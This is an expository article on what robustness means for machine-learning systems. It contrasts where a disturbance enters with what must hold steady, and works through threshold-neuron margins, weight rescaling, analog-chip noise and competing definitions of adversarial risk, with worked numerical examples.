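# Robustness of outputs and robustness to inputs in machine-learning systems

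## What lies between a learning system's input and its output?

In machine learning, engineers fit a program's internal numbers to examples instead of writing rules for the task. These programs label X-ray images, translate text and help steer cars. Such a program is called robust if it keeps working after a change, such as dirt on the camera lens, a reworded question, or a different chip that rounds a number differently. A disturbance is any change whose effect someone wants to test.

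Researchers have not settled what must keep working for a learning system to count as robust. In *Beyond generalization* (2023), the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote describe a field split between narrow technical definitions of robustness and papers that leave its meaning open. Part of the difficulty is that a learning system has several stages. A disturbance can enter at one stage, grow or shrink at the next, and vanish before the output, so whether anything changed depends on which stage someone examines.

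### The parts of the chain

The input is whatever the system receives, such as an image or a typed question. The encoder turns the input into internal numbers, called the representation, and the decoder turns the representation into an output. The decoder can be a single layer that scores possible labels, an image generator, or a layer that scores words plus a rule for choosing among them.

The decoder produces the raw output, which is often not yet what the user wants. The task output is the result the user needs, such as a diagnosis, a working program or a car stopped at a stop sign. Between the raw output and the task output there may be a downstream component, meaning anything that receives the model's output and acts on it. The grader, which is outside this chain, is the rule, program, person or model that decides whether an output is correct or whether two outputs count as the same.

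| Part | Answering a multiple-choice question | Stopping at a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question and its options | A camera image |
| Encoder | Network layers that process the text | Network layers that process the image |
| Representation | Internal numbers for the text so far | Internal numbers for regions of the image |
| Decoder | A scoring layer and a word-choosing rule | A layer that proposes objects and their positions |
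| Raw output | A written reply | A box labelled "stop sign" |
| Downstream component | A program that extracts a letter | Tracker, planner and brake control |
| Task output | The chosen option | A stop at the line |
| Grader | A comparison with the answer key | A check on whether the car crossed the line |

A system's raw output can differ from its task output. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to testing models that use software tools over many steps, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may finish with a message confirming the booking, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads the message could therefore disagree with one that queries the database about the same run.

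Anthropic notes that code-based graders can reject valid answers written in an unexpected form, and that model-based graders can vary from run to run. The same output can therefore receive different scores.

### Vectors, distances and probabilities

A representation is usually one or more vectors, which are lists of numbers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, includes a vector with fifty entries that begins 0.2638, −0.3183, −1.095. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map, fifty numbers specify a point in a fifty-dimensional space. Nobody can picture that space, but the same arithmetic works in it.

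The distance between two points can be measured in more than one way. The entries of the vectors (1, 2) and (4, 6) differ by 3 and 4. The straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is 5. Another common measure is the largest single difference, which is 4. The choice of measure affects which disturbances count as "small". Changing each of 10,000 pixel values in an image by 1 and changing one pixel value by 100 both move the image a straight-line distance of 100, but the largest single difference is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

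Inside a trained language model, the distance between representations can also reflect similarity in meaning. In Jurafsky and Martin's picture of such a space, "sweet" is near "honey" and "candy" and further from "soup". Two nearby representations can still lead to different outputs if the decoder's decision boundary falls between them.

A probability distribution over outputs assigns every possible output a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. After the words "So long and thanks for", a language model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and the rest to other words. To produce text, the system still has to choose a word from this distribution.

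### From a question to a mark

Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an exam question about the output of "a" + "ab" in the programming language Python. The options are (A) Error, (B) aab, (C) ab and (D) a ab, and the right answer is B. The prompt, the text the model receives, contains the question, the options and the word "Answer:".

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides the rest of the process into two stages. A large network turns the tokens into a vector, the hidden representation, and a table of numbers called the unembedding matrix then turns that vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. *Inferring from Logits* (2025) makes the same division and calls the two stages encoding and decoding. Jurafsky and Martin use "decoder" more broadly, for the entire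 kind of model that writes text from left to right, including GPT and Claude. In that sense, a language model has no separate encoder. The narrower sense is the useful one for robustness because it separates a change in the internal numbers from a change in what the system does with them.

A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability is

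$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where *e* is about 2.718 and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose, to keep things small, that the four letters are the only possible tokens and that B scores 1.2, C 0.9, A 0.1 and D −0.5. The probabilities come out at 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The word-choosing rule then picks a token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it always writes B. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so from the same representation it writes B in 44% of runs and a wrong letter in 56%. The margin is the gap in score between the top option and its rival, here 0.3 between B and C. A disturbance that raises C's score by 0.2 changes all four probabilities but not the greedy choice, while one that raises it by 0.4 changes the choice to C.

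Each chosen token joins the prompt before the next is chosen, so one different word early on changes the encoder's input for every later token. The finished reply to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter or three paragraphs of explanation, and an evaluator has to extract a letter from it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, distinguish two ways of doing so. An evaluator can compare the scores of the option letters as the first token, or classify the whole written reply. The two methods can give different answers. For example, *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the reply "A possible answer could be C", which starts with the token A but chooses C.

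Extracting an answer from the full text takes several steps. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a procedure in which a program searches the reply for patterns such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. A second language model then reads the question and the reply and returns a letter. The result of the pattern search is used only if the second model returns nothing. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) illustrates that different extraction rules can take different answers from the same text. After extraction, the grader compares the letter with the answer key. One could also treat the extractor as part of the grader, but either way it can change the score without any change in the model.

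### From an image to a stop

In the car, more steps follow the model. *SoK* (2022), a review of AI security in self-driving, describes a typical design. A detector takes each camera image and outputs boxes with labels. A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next using a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction of where the sign should now appear with the new measurement. Another step estimates the distance to the sign, for instance from the standard size of stop signs, since a sign that looks half as wide is about twice as far away.

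The planner computes a braking distance from the car's speed and a safe deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared. At 40 kilometres per hour that is about 18 metres. If the tracker is still tracking a stop sign when the car comes within that distance of it, the planner starts to slow the car. If the tracker has lost the sign and the car is below its intended speed, the planner speeds the car up. Detection, tracking and planning run twenty times a second, and at 40 kilometres per hour the car covers a little over half a metre between rounds.

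A single image therefore does not determine whether the car stops. If the detector misses the sign in one image, the car can still stop as long as the tracker carries the sign over. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that attacks that fool a detector do not necessarily make a car run the sign. The car can also brake too late when the label is right in every image, for example if the distance estimate reads 25 metres for a sign that is 15 metres away. Someone who checked only the labels would call that system robust even though the car did not stop in time.

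### Stability and correctness

The judged quantity is what must hold steady for the system to count as robust. An observer could pick the label or the stop, and "hold steady" has two meanings in either case.

Stability means that the output stays the same under disturbance, whether or not it was right. A program that screens chest X-rays for pneumonia and answers "no" to every image is perfectly stable. Blurring the image, rotating it or swapping it for another patient's does not change the answer, but the program is wrong about every patient who has pneumonia.

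Correctness under disturbance means that the output is right after the disturbance. Suppose an image classifier labels a sharp photograph of a stop sign "speed limit" and a slightly blurred copy "stop sign". The classifier is correct on the blurred copy but not stable, because its answer changed. If a classifier is right both times, and the disturbance has not altered the right answer, it is also stable. The "no" program shows that a system can be stable without being correct.

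A grader must know the right answer to test correctness, but can test stability with only the two outputs and a rule for when they match. That rule is trivial for labels and much harder to define for paragraphs of text.

### Worst case and average case

Most disturbances come in many versions. For example, there are many ways to blur a photograph or paraphrase a question. An average-case claim describes how often the system succeeds across these versions, while a worst-case claim describes how it performs on the most damaging version within some allowed set.

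A classifier's average accuracy can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy, which is the share of photographs for which it labels every disturbed copy correctly. Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 disturbed copies of each of 1,000 photographs and has an average accuracy of 99%, so it mislabels 1,000 of the 100,000 copies. If those errors are all on copies of the same ten photographs, its worst-case accuracy is also 99%. If it mislabels one copy of each photograph, its worst-case accuracy is zero.

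In symbols, let *h* be the classifier, *x* an input, *y* its right answer, *δ* a disturbance from an allowed set *Δ*, and *ℓ* a penalty for errors. The two kinds of risk are

$$\text{average-case} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

$$\text{worst-case} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Here 𝔼 stands for an average and "sup" for the largest penalty that any allowed disturbance can cause. The second formula is the adversarial risk from *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), which looks for a middle ground between the two formulas. Both average over inputs and differ only in how they treat the disturbances of each input.

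Whether an average-case or a worst-case claim matters depends on where disturbances come from. Fog occurs regardless of a classifier's weak spots, so the average case matters, weighted by how often fog usually occurs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines robustness to common image faults as an average of this kind. An attacker searches for weak spots, so the worst case matters. Average-case claims are far easier to support, because a random sample of disturbances gives an estimate. A single successful attack refutes a worst-case claim, but confirming one takes a proof or a complete check, because even after a thousand failed attacks the next might succeed.

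A similar gap appears when the input stays the same and only the random draw changes. Anthropic points out that an agent that completes a task in 75% of runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, if the runs are independent. The lower figure better reflects how far a customer can rely on the agent to succeed every time.

### Why "the model is robust" is incomplete

The sentence "the model is robust" is incomplete, and Freiesleben and Grote list four things it leaves out. The target is what must stay steady, and the modifier is what changes. The domain is the range of changes considered, and the tolerance is how much the target can move and still count as steady. A tool that supports clinical decisions needs a smaller tolerance than one that filters emails from fraudulent publishers. In the vocabulary above, the target is the judged quantity, and the modifier and its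 domain describe the disturbance.

Their definition is a worst-case one because it requires the target to stay within tolerance for every change in the domain. If the target is the label of a single photograph and the domain is its 100 disturbed copies, a classifier that changes its label on one copy is not robust by this definition, though it scores 99% on the average-case measure of stability. Both results are correct, but they measure different properties, and the word "robust" alone does not show which one is meant.

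Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, build on the same account and also warn that robustness is hard to assess unless the range of changes is specified. They then consider only changes to the input data, and require only that the model's predictive performance hold up. This suits a lot of testing, but it excludes rounding errors inside the computation, which do not change the input data. It also misses changes from one wrong label to another, which do not affect accuracy.

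## Is the contrast about where the disturbance enters or about what must hold steady?

People who contrast input robustness with output robustness can mean two things. Some are distinguishing where the disturbance enters, so a system has input robustness if it copes with changes to its input, and output robustness if it copes with noise that arises later, close to the output. Others are naming what must hold steady, so output robustness means that the output stays the same or nearly so, whatever disturbed it.

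Where the disturbance enters and what must hold steady are separate questions. In the self-driving car, dirt on the lens disturbs the input, while a faulty memory chip disturbs the detector's internal numbers. In either case, one can check whether the detector's label holds steady or whether the car still stops. This gives four robustness claims, and some can be true while others are false.

### What must hold steady

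Which of two systems counts as robust can depend on which quantity must hold steady. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that drives the same way whatever the lighting or road conditions, which may keep its delivery times steady, and another that slows down when snow or leaves hide the road, which may keep it safe. Only the first car would count as robust if speed must hold steady, but the opposite might well be true if safety must.

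Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, separate "robustness of what" from "robustness to what", and they argue that the "what" should follow from the system's purpose. Their example is a filter that selects harmless videos for children. Suppose a disturbance makes the filter block many harmless videos but let no harmful ones through. Its precision (the share of passed videos that are harmless) holds steady, while its recall (the share of harmless videos that it passes) falls. Tamponi and colleagues would put precision first, since blocking a harmless video does less damage than showing a harmful one. Judged by precision, the filter is robust to the disturbance.

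An older definition from language engineering requires very little to hold steady. In *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation*, written for the European Commission, Crouch, Gaizauskas and Netter (1995) count a system as performing a task robustly if it produces some output for every input. They treat accuracy and depth (how much detail the output captures) as separate matters, so a developer might deliberately make a parser (a program that works out the grammar of sentences) shallow but robust. By this definition, a parser that returns a flat list of words for any sentence is perfectly robust, though nearly useless, while one that analyses every sentence correctly except for one that makes it crash is not robust.

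### Targets and modifiers

Freiesleben and Grote's account accommodates both readings because it names the target, which must hold steady, separately from the modifier, which changes. In symbols, a target *T* is robust to a modifier *M* if

$$d_T\big(T,\;T|_{do(M=m)}\big)\le\alpha_T\quad\text{for all } m\in D_M$$

Here $D_M$ is the range of changes considered, $d_T$ measures how far the target has moved, and $\alpha_T$ is the tolerance. The expression *do(M = m)*, which comes from research on causation, means setting the modifier to the value *m* rather than observing it. Night photographs are darker than day photographs and also show different things, so a classifier that does worse at night may not be sensitive to darkness. Darkening a day photograph would show whether it is, because the content stays the same.

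Anything in the process of building and using a model can be a target or a modifier, but a modifier must come before its target to affect it. An image classifier's internal representation can therefore be a target, when someone changes the image and observes the representation, or a modifier, when someone changes the representation and observes the label.

Robustness is not always desirable. Freiesleben and Grote mention saliency maps, pictures meant to show which parts of an image a model relied on. Some of these maps barely change when the model changes, which suggests they reveal little about the model.

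Most definitions in use are narrower than this one. Ben Braiek and Khomh consider only changes in the input data, as does *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools (2026)*. Tamponi and colleagues also mean input changes, although one of the older definitions they collect concerns errors in a model's parameters. Jensen and colleagues consider changes in the task or the environment, which leaves out noise inside the system. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness (2025)* uses the term "input-output robustness", with one tolerance for the distance between two inputs and another for the distance between their outputs. In that term, "input" refers to the disturbance and "output" to the quantity being judged.

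According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults "within the system or the environment in which the system operates". A supplier who tested only altered inputs would cover just part of this requirement.

### The two margins of a threshold neuron

The clearest pair of definitions comes from neuroscience and distinguishes two kinds of robustness by where noise enters. In *Balanced Excitation and Inhibition are Required for High-Capacity, Noise-Robust Neuronal Selectivity*, Rubin, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2017) study a simple model of a nerve cell. The cell multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and is active if the sum reaches a threshold and quiet otherwise. Its task is to be active for some input patterns and quiet for others. Both kinds of robustness are judged by whether the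 cell is in the right state.

Input noise is fluctuation in the incoming signals. It passes through the weights, so larger weights amplify it. If each input fluctuates with standard deviation $\sigma_{in}$, the weighted sum fluctuates with standard deviation $|w|\sigma_{in}$, where $|w|$ is the length of the weight vector. Output noise comes from processes inside the cell, such as a drifting threshold, and from signals unrelated to the task. It adds the same amount of fluctuation whatever the weights are. Despite its name, it enters before the threshold, so it disturbs the sum rather than the finished output.

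Rubin and colleagues define a measure of robustness for each kind of noise:

$$\kappa_{out}=\min_\mu\left|\sum_i w_i x_i^\mu-1\right|\qquad\qquad\kappa_{in}=\frac{\kappa_{out}}{|w|}$$

The index *μ* runs over the patterns, and the threshold is set to 1. Output robustness, $\kappa_{out}$, is the smallest distance between the sum and the threshold. Input robustness, $\kappa_{in}$, is the same distance measured in input space. Moving the input one unit in the direction of the weights changes the sum by $|w|$, so the formula for $\kappa_{in}$ divides by $|w|$. Machine-learning researchers usually call $\kappa_{in}$ the margin.

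Both formulas ignore which side of the threshold a pattern is on, so a cell that was wrong by a wide margin would also get a high score. They therefore make sense only for a cell that already classifies every pattern correctly.

Scaling up a cell's weights can raise its output margin without changing its input margin. Suppose a cell has two inputs, weights (1, −1) and threshold 0, and the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sums are 1 and −1, so the output margin is 1. The weight vector has length √2, or about 1.41, so the input margin is 1/1.41, or about 0.71. Multiplying both weights by 10 changes the sums to 10 and −10 and raises the output margin to 10, but the weight vector is also ten times as long, so the input margin is still about 0.71.

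The error rates below assume bell-shaped noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for noise in the sum and 0.5 for noise in each input.

| Weights | Output margin | Input margin | Errors from noise in the sum | Errors from noise in the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0.71 | 16% | 8% |
| (10, −10) | 10 | 0.71 | practically none | 8% |

The larger weights reduce the effect of noise added to the sum, but not of noise in the inputs, which they amplify as much as the signal. Without noise, the two cells produce the same output for every input.

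That last point depends on the threshold being 0. With a threshold of 1, as in the formulas above, scaling the weights also moves the boundary between active and quiet. For the same two patterns, weights of (2, −2) give an output margin of 1 and an input margin of 0.35, while weights of (20, −20) give 19 and 0.67. Both margins grow, but the cell now computes a different function.

In the example, the weights can grow without limit, and the output margin grows with them. Rubin and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector, because very strong connections would give a real cell implausible firing rates. They ask which weights are best for each kind of robustness, and distinguish two types of solution for a cell with *N* inputs. In an unbalanced solution, the weight vector has a length of around $1/\sqrt N$, or about 0.02 for 3,000 inputs. In a balanced solution, its length is around 1,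 and the positive and negative contributions are each much larger than the threshold but nearly cancel.

The weights with the greatest output robustness have the maximum allowed length, and they are balanced whenever balanced solutions exist. Such solutions exist as long as the cell does not have too many patterns to sort for its number of inputs. The weights with the greatest input robustness are unbalanced over a wide range of conditions. Choosing output robustness sacrifices little input robustness, since the best balanced weights have an input margin close to the maximum, but choosing input robustness can greatly reduce output robustness, because an unbalanced solution has an output margin of only around $1/\sqrt N$.

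Rubin and colleagues confirmed this in simulated memory networks of 2,000 cells. In networks built for output robustness, memories stayed stable under about ten times as much output noise as in networks built for input robustness. The networks built for input robustness were moderately better at recovering a memory from a corrupted starting point.

The distinction also matters for training. In another simulation, the cell learned its task with the same input noise but either weak or strong output noise. The input margin was high in both cases, but the output margin was substantial only after training with strong output noise. Adding noise to the training inputs, a common practice in machine learning, therefore does not guarantee protection against noise that arises inside the system.

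### One function, several implementations

The two cells with threshold 0 compute the same function with different weights. Stock, Harvey and colleagues study this situation in *Synaptic balancing* (2021) for recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to one another. They shrink the weights coming into a unit and enlarge the weights going out of it by the same factor. The network's output stays the same for every input if the unit's response scales in proportion to its input, as it does under the common rule that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

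Stock and colleagues distinguish the sensitivity of the output to the input, of the internal state to the input, and of the output to the internal state. For example, a single unit could multiply a positive input by 2, and an output layer could then multiply the result by 3. Another implementation could produce the same output using 20 and 0.3.

| A small change in... | ...changes... | With weights 2 and 3 | With weights 20 and 0.3 |
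|---|---|---|---|
| the input | the output | by 6 times as much | by 6 times as much |
| the input | the internal state | by 2 times as much | by 20 times as much |
| the internal state | the output | by 3 times as much | by 0.3 times as much |

The sensitivity of the output to the input is the same in both columns because both sets of weights compute the same function, and a function determines how much the output changes between any two inputs. Changing that sensitivity requires computing a different function, which may mean giving different answers. The other two sensitivities depend on the weights, and rescaling the weights reduces one while increasing the other. With weights of 20 and 0.3, an error of 0.1 in the internal state changes the output by 0.03 instead of 0.3, but the internal state changes ten times as much when the input changes.

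Stock and colleagues demonstrate the effect with two small networks that produce identical outputs from the same input. When they inject random noise into the internal units, the networks behave differently. An evaluator who varied only the inputs, on noiseless hardware, could not tell them apart.

Rescaling helps only if the noise has a fixed size. If the internal state is always off by 5%, the output in the example is off by 5% with either pair of weights. *Walking Noise* (Borras, Klein and Fröning, 2022) tested both kinds of noise in small image and speech classifiers, one layer at a time. It points out that most related work tests noise at a network's inputs, whereas noisy hardware disturbs the computation.

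Training with noise of a fixed size made the weights grow, much as the threshold neuron example suggests. In a network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, the average weights were 13 to 51 times as large as in a version whose weights Borras and colleagues had capped. When the noise multiplied the signal instead, the internal values in some networks split into two groups, one of them close to zero, and zero stays zero whatever multiplies it. In some layers, noise with a standard deviation of ten billion then lowered accuracy by no more than ten percentage points.

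Large language models can also implement one function in several ways. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, rotated a model's internal vectors and adjusted the weights to cancel the rotation, which leaves the output identical at full precision. They tried 100 random rotations on LLaMA-2 7B, each time rounding its weights and internal values to 4 bits. Average accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks differed by 13 points between the best and worst rotations.

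A good rotation spreads a few extreme values over many coordinates, so the rounding can be finer. However, *KBBQ (2026)* finds that rotations reliably help with integer formats but help little, or do harm, with floating-point formats, whose steps are finer for small numbers than for large ones. A rotation can therefore make an implementation more robust to one kind of internal disturbance without protecting it against another.

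### Does output robustness reduce to input robustness?

The distinction seems unnecessary for a program that makes no random draws and runs on hardware that makes no errors. Such a program is a function, so its output cannot change unless its input does, and output robustness is just robustness to changes in the input.

Defining the contrast by where the disturbance enters fails when noise arises inside the system. Analog chips, which save energy by computing with physical quantities such as electrical currents, are an example. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) lists noise from programming the chip's memory, from reading it and from heat, none of which changes the prompt. In *Beyond Autoregression* (2026), Feng, Ye and colleagues ran language models partly on a cluster of 16 analog chips. Models that refine a whole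 passage over several rounds tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in their weights as models that write one token after another.

A system can be completely robust to changes in its input but sensitive to noise in its internal state. Suppose a network stores two copies of its input, multiplies each by 100 and outputs the difference. The output is zero for every input, so changing the input never affects it. But if noise shifts one copy by 0.1, the output becomes 10. No input could have produced that internal state, because every input makes the two copies equal.

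A defender of the objection could reply that internal noise is one more input. It can be treated that way mathematically, and in Freiesleben and Grote's terms the noise is another modifier. But "input" then means more than the image or the prompt, and a test that varies only images or prompts doesn't measure robustness to the noise.

The objection also fails if we convert internal noise into an equivalent change of the ordinary input, because the conversion requires the cell's weights, which cannot be determined from its answers to noiseless inputs. In the two-input cell, shifting the sum by 1 has the same effect as moving the input by 0.71 when the weights are (1, −1), but by only 0.07 when they are (10, −10).

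For the threshold neuron, a large output margin guarantees a reasonable input margin. Rubin and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector, so the input margin is at least the output margin divided by that cap. But a neuron with a large input margin may still not tolerate noise in the sum.

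## When does a changed input count against a classifier?

Researchers still disagree about when a change to the input exposes a fault in a classifier, even if only a single label is being judged. If a blurred photograph gets a different label from the sharp one, the classifier may have made a mistake or corrected one, or the blur may have hidden so much that the old label no longer fits. A tester therefore has to decide what to compare the new label with.

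### Three comparisons

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in use by this comparison. Let *h(x)* be the label that the classifier gives to an input *x*, *c(x)* the true label, and *x′* a changed version of *x* at a distance of at most *r*. Each definition yields a risk, which is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change counts as a failure:

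$$\text{prediction change} = \Pr_x\big[\exists x':\ h(x')\neq h(x)\big]$$

$$\text{corrupted instance} = \Pr_x\big[\exists x':\ h(x')\neq c(x)\big]$$

$$\text{error region} = \Pr_x\big[\exists x':\ h(x')\neq c(x')\big]$$

The prediction-change definition compares the classifier's label for the changed input with its label for the original input, so it tests stability. The corrupted-instance definition compares the classifier's label for the changed input with the true label of the original input. The error-region definition compares it with the true label of the changed input, so a failure means that the classifier mislabels the changed input.

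The definitions agree when two conditions hold, which Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness (the classifier labels every original input correctly) and truth proximity (no allowed change alters the true label). Initial correctness alone makes prediction change and corrupted instance the same, and truth proximity alone makes corrupted instance and error region the same. Photographs that look unchanged to a person often satisfy both conditions, at least roughly. That may be why papers often leave their definition implicit, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes.

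### An example with three answers

Suppose each input is a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The true label is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for all others, but the classifier outputs 1 only for inputs of at least 0.5. It is wrong between 0 and 0.5, a quarter of the range, so its ordinary error is 25%. Now suppose each input can move by up to 0.2 in either direction.

Under prediction change, an input fails if it can cross 0.5. The inputs that can are those between 0.3 and 0.7, which cover a length of 0.4 out of 2, so the risk is 20%.

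Under the corrupted-instance definition, every input between 0 and 0.5 fails, because the classifier is already wrong there and a change of zero is allowed. Inputs between 0.5 and 0.7 also fail, since their true label is 1 and an allowed change can move them below 0.5, where the classifier outputs 0. Negative inputs pass because their true label is 0 and no allowed change can bring them up to 0.5. The failures therefore run from 0 to 0.7, which is 35% of inputs.

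Under the error-region definition, an input fails if an allowed change can move it to a point between 0 and 0.5. Inputs from −0.2 to 0.7 therefore fail, and they make up 45% of all inputs.

The gaps between these figures come from two groups of inputs. The classifier mislabels inputs between 0 and 0.3, and moving them doesn't change its prediction, so they fail under corrupted instance but not under prediction change. It labels inputs between −0.2 and 0 correctly, and its prediction stays the same when they move. But moving them past 0 changes the true label, so they fail only under error region.

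The order of the three figures depends on the classifier. Here are the same calculations for a perfect classifier and for one that outputs 0 for every input:

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 from 0.5 upward | 25% | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Outputs 1 from 0 upward (always right) | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Always outputs 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 60% |

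Under the prediction-change definition, the constant classifier is the most robust of the three, and the perfect classifier is no more robust than the one with the misplaced threshold, which has 25% error. Under the error-region definition, the perfect classifier has zero risk, as Diochnos and colleagues think it should, because no change can make it wrong. They also describe a stricter definition, under which the new label must differ from the true labels of both the original and the changed input. Under that definition, the risk in the example is 35% for the classifier with the misplaced threshold and 0% for the perfect one.

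### Fifty bits or ten

The definitions can differ by much more than this. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of 100 random bits, where the true label is 1 exactly when every bit in a chosen set is 1. Their learning algorithm starts by requiring all 100 bits to be 1 and drops the requirement for a bit whenever that bit is 0 in a training example with label 1. If the true rule involves 20 bits, only about one string in a million has label 1. A training set of 7,232 examples almost never includes such a string, so the algorithm almost always keeps all 100 requirements.

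The resulting classifier outputs 0 for nearly every string and is almost always right. To make it output 1, an attacker has to set every bit to 1, which takes about 50 changes to an average string. Causing an error takes only about 10 changes, because setting the 20 relevant bits to 1 makes the true label 1 while the classifier still outputs 0. In the simulations, the average number of changes needed was about 50 under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, and about half the number of bits in the true rule under the error-region definition.

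Someone who reported only the figure of 50 would be describing a classifier that ignores its input almost completely.

### A theorem about bit strings

Diochnos and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for every classifier that makes some errors, when the inputs are uniformly distributed strings of *n* bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings and *n* is large, an attacker who can change about $1.17\sqrt n$ bits in each string can raise the error to 50%, and about $2.34\sqrt n$ bits are enough for 99%. Bounds that hold for every *n* are slightly weaker, at $1.52\sqrt n$ and $3.04\sqrt n$. With 10,000 bits, the large-*n* figures are 117 and 234 changes, roughly 1% and 2% of the string.

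The proof treats the strings that the classifier gets wrong as a region, and bounds the number of strings within a given number of changes of it. No region of the same size grows more slowly than a ball, such as the set of all strings with fewer than a certain number of 1s. The number of 1s in a random string averages *n*/2, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt n/2$. A ball containing 1% of strings therefore ends about 2.33 standard deviations below the average, which is just under $1.17\sqrt n$. Allowing that many changes extends the ball to the average, so that it covers half of all strings, and allowing twice as many extends it to 99%.

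The theorem holds only under the error-region definition. Consider a classifier that always outputs 0, in a task where 1% of strings have true label 1. The prediction-change risk is 0% and the corrupted-instance risk stays at 1%, however many bits the attacker changes. The error-region risk rises to 50% and beyond, but only because the attacker turns strings whose true label is 0 into strings whose true label is 1.

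*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the result to many other input distributions. It also proves a version for prediction change, with the added assumption that the classifier is not almost constant (for instance, that no single label covers more than 99% of inputs). None of these theorems applies directly to photographs or recordings, whose distributions are unknown and far from uniform.

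### When a small change alters the right answer

Truth proximity can fail for real images too. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, it was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original image's correct label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered images within that limit to try to turn one digit into another, and asked people to label the results. People saw a different digit in 37% of the images altered by a program and 88% of those altered by hand. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the program-altered images and 12% of the hand-altered ones.

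The guarantee was valid but covered the wrong property. If an image of a 3 is changed to show a 5 and a classifier still outputs "3", it passes under the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the output with the original image's correct label. It fails under the error-region definition, which uses the changed image's correct label. The second result seems better if the system's job is to read what is on the page.

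A single size limit meant to rule out changes that alter the digit will be too generous for some images and too strict for others, because some images lie close to another class and others far from it. A better measure of distance would help, but one that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. As Tramèr and colleagues show, one could use such a measure to label any new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

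Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found a milder version of the problem with much smaller changes, at most 8 steps on the usual 255-step pixel scale. They attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and their best classifier kept the original label on 74% of the attacked images. In a small study with human labellers, they estimated that the original label no longer fit about 10% of the attacked images. A classifier that labelled every image as people do would therefore score only about 90% on a benchmark that uses the original labels, and the other 10% would be counted as a lack of robustness.

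The obvious objection to the error-region definition is that it needs a true label for every changed input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* adopts the corrupted-instance definition because such labels are usually unavailable. Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining a property is separate from estimating it, so a tester can aim to measure error-region robustness and use either of the other two definitions as an approximation.

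That reply works when the disturbance changes the thing the system is supposed to judge, but not when it affects only the measurement of that thing. If static on a phone line makes "fifteen" sound like "fifty", the caller still said "fifteen", and a transcription system should recover that word even though anyone listening to the recording would write "fifty". The user needs the true label of the original input, so the corrupted-instance definition is correct here rather than an approximation.

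### The case for leaving truth out

A tester can check for prediction change without true labels, and so can use any amount of unlabelled data. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, also defend this criterion on principle. They postulate that robustness is separate from accuracy, and accept that a constant classifier is therefore always maximally robust. They add that the two objectives need not conflict.

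They then show how to put the two back together. Suppose a classifier has accuracy *α* on the original inputs, the disturbance alters the true label with probability at most *ε*, and it alters the classifier's label with probability *δ*. The accuracy on disturbed inputs, judged by their own true labels, is then at least

$$\alpha-\varepsilon-\delta$$

If a classifier is 95% accurate, and the disturbance changes the true label for 2% of inputs and the prediction for 3%, at least 90% of the disturbed inputs get the right label. This is because a correct prediction stays correct when neither the true label nor the prediction changes. The constant classifier is not a serious problem for this approach, because its low accuracy *α* makes the guarantee poor even though its predictions never change (*δ* = 0).

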